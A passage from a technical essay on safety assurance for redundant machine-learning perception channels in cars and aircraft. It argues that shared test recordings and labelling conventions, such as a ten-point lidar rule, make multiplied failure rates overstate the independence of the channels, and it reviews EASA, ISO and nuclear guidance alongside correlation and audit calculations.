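| Test data and training data | The camera detector's test contains no recording from its training | No, because the ten-point rule also applies to the test recordings |
| Verifiers and developers | People outside the camera team assemble and run its test | Only if they also write their own labelling guideline |
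| The two channels' test evidence | The lidar detector's test data and labels come from a different source than the camera detector's | Only if at least one source does not use the ten-point rule |

Guidance written for learned components deals mostly with test data and verifiers, and much less with the relationship between channels.

### Test data that the model has not seen

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, covers dataset independence in Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper applies to systems that assist people or work with them. It isn't binding, but companies can use it to prepare an application for approval.

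Applicants should divide their data into training, validation and test sets, with stricter independence requirements for more critical applications. For safety-related applications, they should allocate the test data independently of the rest, which EASA explains as meaning that the test set shares no data points with the other sets.

A random split of one collection can meet that definition even if it puts consecutive frames of the same pedestrian in both the training and test data. Applicants can set stricter conditions in their own data requirements, and they would need to for a driving system.

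In their 2021 joint principles for good machine learning practice, the US, Canadian and British medical device regulators say developers should also consider dependence between training and test data that comes from the patients, the site or the way the data were acquired. For a carmaker, the equivalent sources would be the pedestrians, the streets and the recording vehicle.

EASA also warns that if a model performs poorly and the applicant corrects the data or changes the training settings, the test set may no longer be valid, and the applicant may need a new one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss flight-software company Daedalean, adds that developers can evaluate several models on the test data, but only under careful control.

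The concept paper also asks applicants for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how far a model's error rate in operation may differ from its error rate during development:

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

Here E_in is the error rate during development, E_out is the expected error rate in operation, ε is the tolerated gap, and δ is the accepted chance that the gap is larger. Bounds calculated from a model's complexity are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks, so for now EASA suggests that applicants can use a large separate test set instead. For n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the gap should be at most about 0.43 percentage points.

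The bound doesn't cover labelling errors, though. In the running example, missing labels alone make the measured joint miss rate 0.90 percentage points lower than the true one, which is more than twice that gap.

### What counts as a correct label

EASA asks applicants to look for annotation errors and to pay special attention to verifying the labels that serve as ground truth. It also lists reliance on a single data source as a possible cause of error. Under EASA's concept paper, the applicant defines what counts as a correct label by writing and reviewing a set of annotation requirements, which annotators follow when they label each data point. If those requirements exclude some people from labelling, checking the labels against them won't reveal the omission. EASA's data-management objectives neither require nor forbid separate annotation requirements for the test data.

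The checks that EASA suggests for completeness and representativeness look for missing situations, so they can't find missing labels. One completeness check divides the operating conditions into cells and counts the data points in each. Another plots the data in two or three dimensions and looks for empty areas. To check whether the data are representative, applicants can estimate how likely it is that a dataset comes from the expected distribution, which requires no labels.

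A worked example from the British standards body BSI has a labelling rule better suited to safety. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification for AI in road vehicles to a detector that finds traffic signs in camera images. Annotators must draw a box around the whole sign, including any hidden part, so the label is based on the sign itself rather than on how much of it the camera recorded. Their training covers partly hidden signs.

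The project checks the accuracy of the labelled boxes in a random sample. This check is more likely to reveal a badly placed box than a missing one.

Hawkins notes that labelling errors become more likely as the team grows and people's practices vary. Training everyone to follow the same rules reduces this variation, but this helps less when a project tests a redundant pair of detectors than when it tests a single one, because omissions that labellers make consistently remain.

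Under the medical principles, developers should use the best available methods to produce a reference standard and should understand its limitations. For the driving data, understanding the limitations would include finding out which people the ten-point rule excludes.

### Verifiers from outside the development team

The BSI use case uses about 52,000 images of traffic signs from German roads, in 43 classes. The developers set aside a fifth of each class for internal testing and train many candidate models. They keep the models that meet the requirements on the internal test data, then choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. Because the developers use the internal test data to choose a model, these data are a development test set.

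People who take no part in development then create a separate verification dataset. They add extra images at the extremes of the expected conditions and, after discussions with domain experts, combinations of conditions that are especially hard for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as fog with partly hidden signs in low light. The same division into development, internal test and verification data appears in AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and others at the University of York developed for arguing that a learned component is safe.

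Under this arrangement, different people build the dataset and use a new sampling plan, but the dataset may not contain new scenes. Where real images of a condition are unavailable, the project alters existing ones, for example by adding haze. This can improve the ground truth if the altered images keep the labels from the clear originals, because the haze makes signs harder for the detector to find but can't have affected the annotators. However, a sign that the annotators overlooked in the clear image remains unlabelled in the hazy one. If the verifiers of two redundant detectors both alter images from the same collection, both tests also have that collection's gaps.

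Aviation guidance also includes an independent check of the data. Cima and colleagues describe a W-shaped development process, which adapts the traditional V-shaped one to machine learning. In the V shape, engineers work down from the requirements to a finished component, then back up through tests against those requirements. The W shape adds steps for preparing data, training the model and evaluating it before engineers transfer it to the aircraft's computers.

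The W-shaped process also includes "independent data and learning verification", which checks that developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the requirements. This step was called "data verification" in the first version, from 2020, and EASA renamed it in its 2021 guidance. An outside reviewer has less reason than a team member to overlook a problem.

### Separate evidence for each channel

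Part 9 of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers the analysis of dependent failures, which engineers use to look for causes that could make two supposedly independent elements fail together. Shared test data would fit naturally into this analysis. Engineers could list the acceptance dataset, the labelling supplier and the labelling convention alongside more familiar shared causes, such as a common power supply.

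ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), tailors and extends ISO 26262 for AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly to allow detailed requirements. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

Hawkins lists many of the specification's requirements. A project must analyse its datasets for insufficiencies, identify their root causes and determine whether they could violate a safety requirement. It must also test AI components in the integrated system and, where possible, on their own. None of the listed requirements concerns whether two channels share test data or labels. A project could still use the dataset analysis to check whether an insufficiency affects both channels, and it could count their joint failures in an integrated test if the test's labels are correct.

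Requirements for a single component can't limit joint failures very tightly. The vehicle in the BSI use case has several parallel processing channels, but the example develops the safety argument for one component. That component must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the vehicle's path.

Suppose a second detector has to meet the same requirement, and each detector misses exactly 5% of the frames:

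| How the misses overlap | Frames that both miss |
|---|---|
| No overlap | 0% |
| Independent | 0.25% |
| Complete overlap | 5% |

Each detector satisfies its requirement in all three cases, although complete overlap produces twenty times as many joint misses as independence would. The project therefore also needs a requirement for the pair.

EASA's objectives for managing data and verifying a trained model also apply to one model at a time. They do not include keeping that model's test data or labels separate from those of a redundant channel. The applicant measures the final model's performance on the test data and passes the result to the safety assessment.

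ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on the use of AI in safety functions, applies across industries. According to ISO, the road vehicle specification adapts several parts of it, including its patterns for redundant architectures. Such patterns can help an engineer decide where to put a second channel, but they don't determine where the test labels come from. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which also applies across industries, was still in preparation in April 2026, when its third part was a committee draft.

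The nuclear industry has a precedent for separating the tests of redundant channels. NUREG/CR-7007, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on diversity in digital protection systems, treats separate test teams as a form of diversity, which fits Popov and Littlewood's result on shared test cases.

However, separate teams probably give more protection for conventional software than for learned components. Testers of a reactor protection system can derive test cases and expected results from its written requirements, so a second team may well produce its own. Two teams that test pedestrian detectors can buy the same recordings and labels from one supplier, even if they belong to different companies.

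For similar protection, learned channels would also need separate development test data, and acceptance labels that follow a different convention from the training labels.

### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA is also developing binding rules. It published the first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to a section of the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

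EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. The new issue adds AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, and covers advanced automation in which the human user may not be present. Test evidence is more important for such systems because there may be no user to notice what the system missed.

For now, regulators and industry intend to keep learned components out of the most critical functions. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be. The framework also rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

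The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set a similar limit in their joint draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use, according to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. The target date in a EUROCAE list of planned documents was later, 31 December 2026.

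The draft also excludes development assurance levels A and B, which aviation engineers assign to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The highest level it allows, C, is for functions whose failure would have major but less severe effects. SAE International and EUROCAE present the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. They also treat machine-learning safety as a matter of meeting performance thresholds, so whether a system passes depends heavily on the labels used to measure its performance.

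The limit could make redundancy more attractive. Under ARP4754A, an established guideline for developing aircraft systems, a manufacturer can sometimes cover a hazardous failure with two independent level C items instead of one level B item. Two learned detectors might then be acceptable for a function that neither would be allowed to perform alone. But the manufacturer would have to show that the detectors are independent, which would be difficult if they shared a labelling convention.

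## How much reliability can a safety case claim from shared test evidence?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it relies on two redundant channels, it must include an estimate of how often both will fail together. The easiest way to get that estimate is to multiply the channels' separate failure probabilities.

### Why multiplying is attractive

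As calculated earlier, showing directly that a pair's joint failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million demands. If the channels are independent, it is enough to show that each channel's failure probability is below 10⁻³. Having 95% confidence in both results together takes about 3,700 demands per channel, so the two tests use about 1/400 as much data as the direct test.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how much labelled test data redundancy could save for automated cars. On their most favourable assumptions, direct evidence that a perception system is much safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Two independent subsystems would need only 52 million images, which would cost about €40 million to label at the same rate.

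The saving disappears quickly if the channels' failures are correlated. For two channels with the same failure probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ p² + ρp

where ρ is the correlation between their failures: 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. When p is small, ρ is roughly the chance that B fails on a demand where A fails, much like Bishop's β.

With p at 10⁻³, the joint probability is close to 10⁻⁶ only if ρ is well below 10⁻³. Even showing that ρ is below 10⁻³ takes as much data as the direct test. An engineer would need to see about 3,000 failures of A with B working every time, which would take about three million demands because A fails only once in a thousand. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different calculation.

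They also measured ρ for pairs of small image-recognition networks:

| | Handwritten letters | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| All three different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Separate training data accounted for nearly all of the reduction. For the letters, a correlation of 0.58 means that when one network was wrong, the other was wrong about 62% of the time, compared with 10% overall. Training the networks to make different errors lowered the correlation to below 0.3 but also cut average accuracy from 91% to 72%. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25.

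These were simple networks with high error rates, so the figures may not apply to a good pedestrian detector. The two networks in each pair also shared test labels, so wrong labels may have raised some of the correlations.

Data from real car sensors also show a correlation. The counts that Cao and colleagues published for a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes give a ρ of about 0.31 for labelled pedestrians. Part of this correlation probably arises because faraway people are hard to detect with either sensor.

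In the running example, the correlation ρ between the camera and lidar detectors' failures is about 0.0001 on the labelled pedestrians but 0.47 on all pedestrians. Measuring ρ on the labelled pedestrians before multiplying the two failure rates would therefore wrongly suggest that the detectors fail independently.

### What a small correlation does to a vote

Some designs use three sensors and act on what at least two of them report. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) models such a vote with the *beta-binomial distribution*. The sensors err independently within any one situation, but their error probability varies between situations according to a beta distribution with mean p. This is a specific form of Eckhardt and Lee's idea of varying difficulty.

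The probability that at least two of the three sensors err works out as

[p² + ρp(1 − p)] × [3 − 2(p(1 − ρ) + 2ρ) / (1 + ρ)]

which is close to 3p² + 3ρp when p and ρ are both small. With p at 10⁻³, the model gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both of two channels fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
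| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

At a correlation of 0.3, the vote fails only 1.6 times less often than a single sensor.

Correlation between errors has a larger effect when the sensors are very reliable. In a case study by Berk and colleagues, each sensor makes one safety-relevant error in ten million hours. A correlation of only 10⁻⁵ makes the voting system's error rate about seven million times as high as it would be with independent errors. The resulting rate is still only about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, so a weak correlation need not make a system dangerous, but a calculation that assumes independence would greatly underestimate the error rate.

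They also calculated how long each sensor must drive without an error to show that the whole system makes fewer than one error in ten million hours. Each sensor needs 40 hours if the errors are independent, up to 5,900 hours if ρ is at most 10⁻⁴, and 19 million hours if the sensors always err together. Justifying the 40 hours therefore requires showing that the sensors' errors are very nearly independent.

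Using a single value of ρ is also a simplification. Berk and colleagues (2018) note that the beta-binomial model cannot represent some extreme kinds of dependence. A labelling rule that trains every detector not to detect the same people may well produce dependence of this kind.

Voting can be less accurate than the best channel alone if the channels differ in quality. Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* compared three kinds of model on handwritten digits. At least one of the three was right on 99.34% of the images, compared with 98.91% for the best model alone. But a majority vote does not always beat the best model, because two weaker models can outvote it.

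### Measuring the pair directly

In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) point out that research had found no simple upper limit for the correlation between two channels. They conclude that an assessor must evaluate the pair as a whole, and examine whether also recording each channel's own failures helps.

In one example, before the test, the assessor knows that channel A fails on one demand in 1,000 and channel B on one in 2,000, and considers every joint failure probability from 0 to 0.0005 equally likely. The test has 10,000 demands and no joint failures.

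| What the assessor sees | Median estimate of the joint failure probability | 95% chance that it is below |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Only that the pair never failed | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A failed alone 10 times and B 5 times | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Neither channel ever failed | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the last row, a perfect test raises the estimate. The assessor is certain that both channels sometimes fail, and if their failures coincide, fewer demands cause any failure. A perfect run is therefore about 150 times as likely with complete overlap as with none. An assessor who saw such a result should also question the scoring, since a perfect run is very unlikely either way.

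Recording the individual failures lowered the 95% limit from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, a useful but modest reduction. All of these figures are valid only if the test detects every failure.

### The limit set by wrong labels

Reference defects put a limit on what any such test can support. Let u be the share of operational demands whose label is wrong or missing. Each joint failure falls on a demand with a correct label or on one with a defective label:

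P(both fail) = P(both fail and the label is correct) + P(both fail and the label is defective)

The test counts every joint failure on a correctly labelled demand, so the first term is no larger than the measured joint failure rate, apart from sampling error. The second term cannot be larger than u. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ measured joint failure rate + u

In the running example, the measured rate is 0.01% and u is 1%, which gives a limit of 1.01%. The true rate for the camera and lidar detectors is 0.91%, close to that limit. For the camera and thermal detectors, the limit is far above the true rate because the thermal detector finds everyone the labels omit. Someone who looks only at the labels can't tell these two cases apart.

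The project has to estimate u from a separate audit. If auditors check 10,000 demands and find no defect, u could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. Suppose the project also runs three million demands without a joint failure, which limits the measured part to 10⁻⁶. The two limits add up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from the labels, so the tests alone cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁶. Running another three million demands with labels from the same source would barely lower this total.

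Each of those two limits has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence. This follows from a rule in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025): if a conclusion needs several claims to be true, the doubt about it is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims, even if they are correlated. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts throughout a large argument, because the total soon becomes too pessimistic to be useful, but adding them works well for two claims. To keep 95% confidence overall, the project can allow each limit a 2.5% risk, which raises the combined limit to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴.

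The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The audit's own reference is right.** If auditors find only three quarters of the defects, the limit on u rises from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. If they apply the ten-point rule themselves, the audit says nothing about the people whom the rule omits.
- **The auditors sample demands, not existing labels.**
- **The labels contain few people who aren't there.** Invented people whom the detectors also report would add successes to the test and lower the measured rate.
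- **The recordings represent real operation.** Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs on the road, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

A 95% confidence level also doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Berk and colleagues consider a case in which only a fifth of the systems tested meet their target and half of those pass the test. With the usual 5% risk of passing a system that misses its target, roughly 30% of the systems that pass do not meet theirs.

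### Combining several lines of evidence

A safety case rarely depends on one test result. Burton describes arguments that combine measured failure rates, targeted tests of a model's weaknesses, and evidence that other parts of the system catch its errors during operation. If these lines of evidence have different flaws, they can justify more confidence together than any one of them could alone.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied an argument with two legs, a test without failures and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The test depends on an oracle to recognise wrong outputs. Someone who doubts the specification will probably doubt the oracle too, since both express what the system should do. For a learned channel, the reference labels serve as the oracle and also replace much of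 the specification.

Suppose a safety claim rests on two legs, each with a 10% chance of being misleading, and loses its support only if both are. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 1%. Now suppose that half of each leg's 10% comes from a labelling convention that both use. There is then a 5% chance that the convention is wrong and misleads both legs, which raises the total chance that both are misleading to about 5.3%. Adding more legs that use the same convention can never bring the chance that all of them are misleading below 5%.

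Littlewood and Wright's own model has more variables. In one plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt to a third of what remained after testing alone. In others, a second leg that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it. They leave open whether this would happen with real experts and real systems, but the perfect test in the previous example is similar, because a result that favours the channels can also be a reason to suspect the evidence.

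### A second channel that might have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby propose an argument that avoids multiplying two failure rates. Channel A is a complex system that will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults at all, and the assessor estimates the probability that it does have one. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, because B handles every demand that A misses.
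2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fact about the whole channel. It does not change from one demand to the next, so learning that B is imperfect doesn't make A more likely to fail on a particular demand.

If the two probabilities are known, this gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

An assessor estimating channel A's chance of failing on a demand and channel B's chance of being imperfect may have doubts that affect both estimates, such as whether the safety requirements are right. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels. They suggest that 10⁻⁵ is a plausible and cautious value for C in a well-designed system. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the estimated probability that the system fails on a demand is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ ×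 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

This approach is particularly useful when A is a learned channel. If label defects hide up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ of A's failures, A's failure probability could be 1.3 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³. But the calculation multiplies that by B's 1%, so the total rises only to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. This works only if nothing about B depends on the same labels.

A second learned pedestrian detector can't serve as B, because nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. A short conventional program might serve as B if its task is narrow enough, such as stopping the car for any solid obstacle directly ahead. But if its specification excludes obstacles with fewer than ten laser points, the ten-point rule is again a common cause of failure, and C has to be much larger.

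The system must also let the simple channel act. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer acted on its alarm only if both fuel computers had failed. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam.

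### A procedure for assessors

An assessor can look for this kind of problem in any safety case with redundant learned channels:

1. List what each piece of evidence depends on: recordings, sampling plan, labels, convention, scoring software and people.
2. Mark everything that appears more than once, including anything that the tests share with the channels' training.
3. For each shared item, ask which defect in it would pass every test.
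4. For each such defect, separate the source, audit it or reduce the claim.

Safety engineers call a reason that would undermine an argument a *defeater*. A safety case usually has more defeaters than a project can investigate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how to rank them by how much they would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether they would break the argument's logic, how likely they are to be right and how much work it would take to resolve them. A labelling rule shared by both channels should rank high, because it affects every measured rate and someone can check it by reading the guideline.

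Suppose the safety case for the camera and lidar detectors contains four pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it depends on | What happens to people with fewer than ten laser points |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector's acceptance test | Shared recordings, labels and scoring | A miss does not count |
| Lidar detector's acceptance test | Shared recordings, labels and scoring | A miss does not count |
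| Supplier's second check of the labels | The supplier's guideline | The checker agrees that they need no box |
| Comparison of the two detectors' outputs | Shared recordings, and training labels under the same convention | Both detectors ignore 90 of the 100 |

The safety case seems to have four lines of support, but all four depend on the ten-point rule. The assessor can then work through the possible defects:

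| Possible defect | Would the existing evidence expose it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator overlooked a clearly visible child | Probably, in the second check | Estimate how many such errors remain |
| The rule omits people between parked vans | No, except for the few whom only one detector reports | Relabel, audit or reduce the claim |
| The scoring software drops some boxes | No | Correct the software and rescore the stored outputs |
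| Nobody recorded streets near schools | No | Record them, or keep the car off those streets |

For the ten-point rule, the project starts with an audit. In the example from the previous discussion of audits, relabelling 2,000 pedestrians reveals 20 without a box. The evidence then supports these upper limits on the joint miss rate, each at roughly 95% confidence or better:

| Basis for the claim | Upper limit |
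|---|---|
| Joint misses under the original labels, if these are complete | 0.056% |
| The same, plus the limit on u from the audit | 1.6% |
| Joint misses corrected with the audit results | 1.4% |

Multiplying the two detectors' measured miss rates would have given 0.01%. The true rate is 0.91%.

The project could claim only 1.4%, but that is hardly better than the 1.9% each detector misses alone. It could also replace the lidar detector with the thermal one and record new drives, labelled under a separate convention. If the new pair misses one of 10,000 people, and an audit of 10,000 people finds no label defect, the upper limit falls to about 0.09%. A much lower limit would require more data for both the test and the audit.

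The safety case should state the conditions along with the number, so that a reviewer who disagrees knows which condition to challenge. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, each step of the argument has a "sideclaim" that records what must be true for the step to hold. Here the sideclaim would be that the auditors did not use the ten-point rule and that the recordings represent the streets where the car will drive.

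### If full independence is unattainable

Engineers may object that this requirement is impossible to meet. All annotators are human, all the sensors record the same street, and there may be only a few suppliers. Even an auditor's reference would have to be checked against yet another reference.

The objection is right about independence, but the claim doesn't require it. A joint test with correct labels measures how often the channels fail together, whatever the reason. The limit based on u also holds however strongly the channels' errors depend on errors in the labels. The project needs a reference whose errors are rare compared with the failure rate it wants to claim. For a claim of 1%, an audit of a few thousand people may be enough. For 10⁻⁶, probably no reference based on human labelling is good enough, and the project needs a different argument, such as one based on a very simple second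 channel.

Partial separation is still worthwhile. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, lowering the correlation between their failures from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the probability that both fail on the same demand by a factor of about nine.

Checking references has to stop at some point, and assessors in other industries already accept this. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because some doubt about the requirements and common causes always remains. A project that can't separate its labels any further can likewise claim a failure probability no lower than that of the errors it has been unable to rule out.
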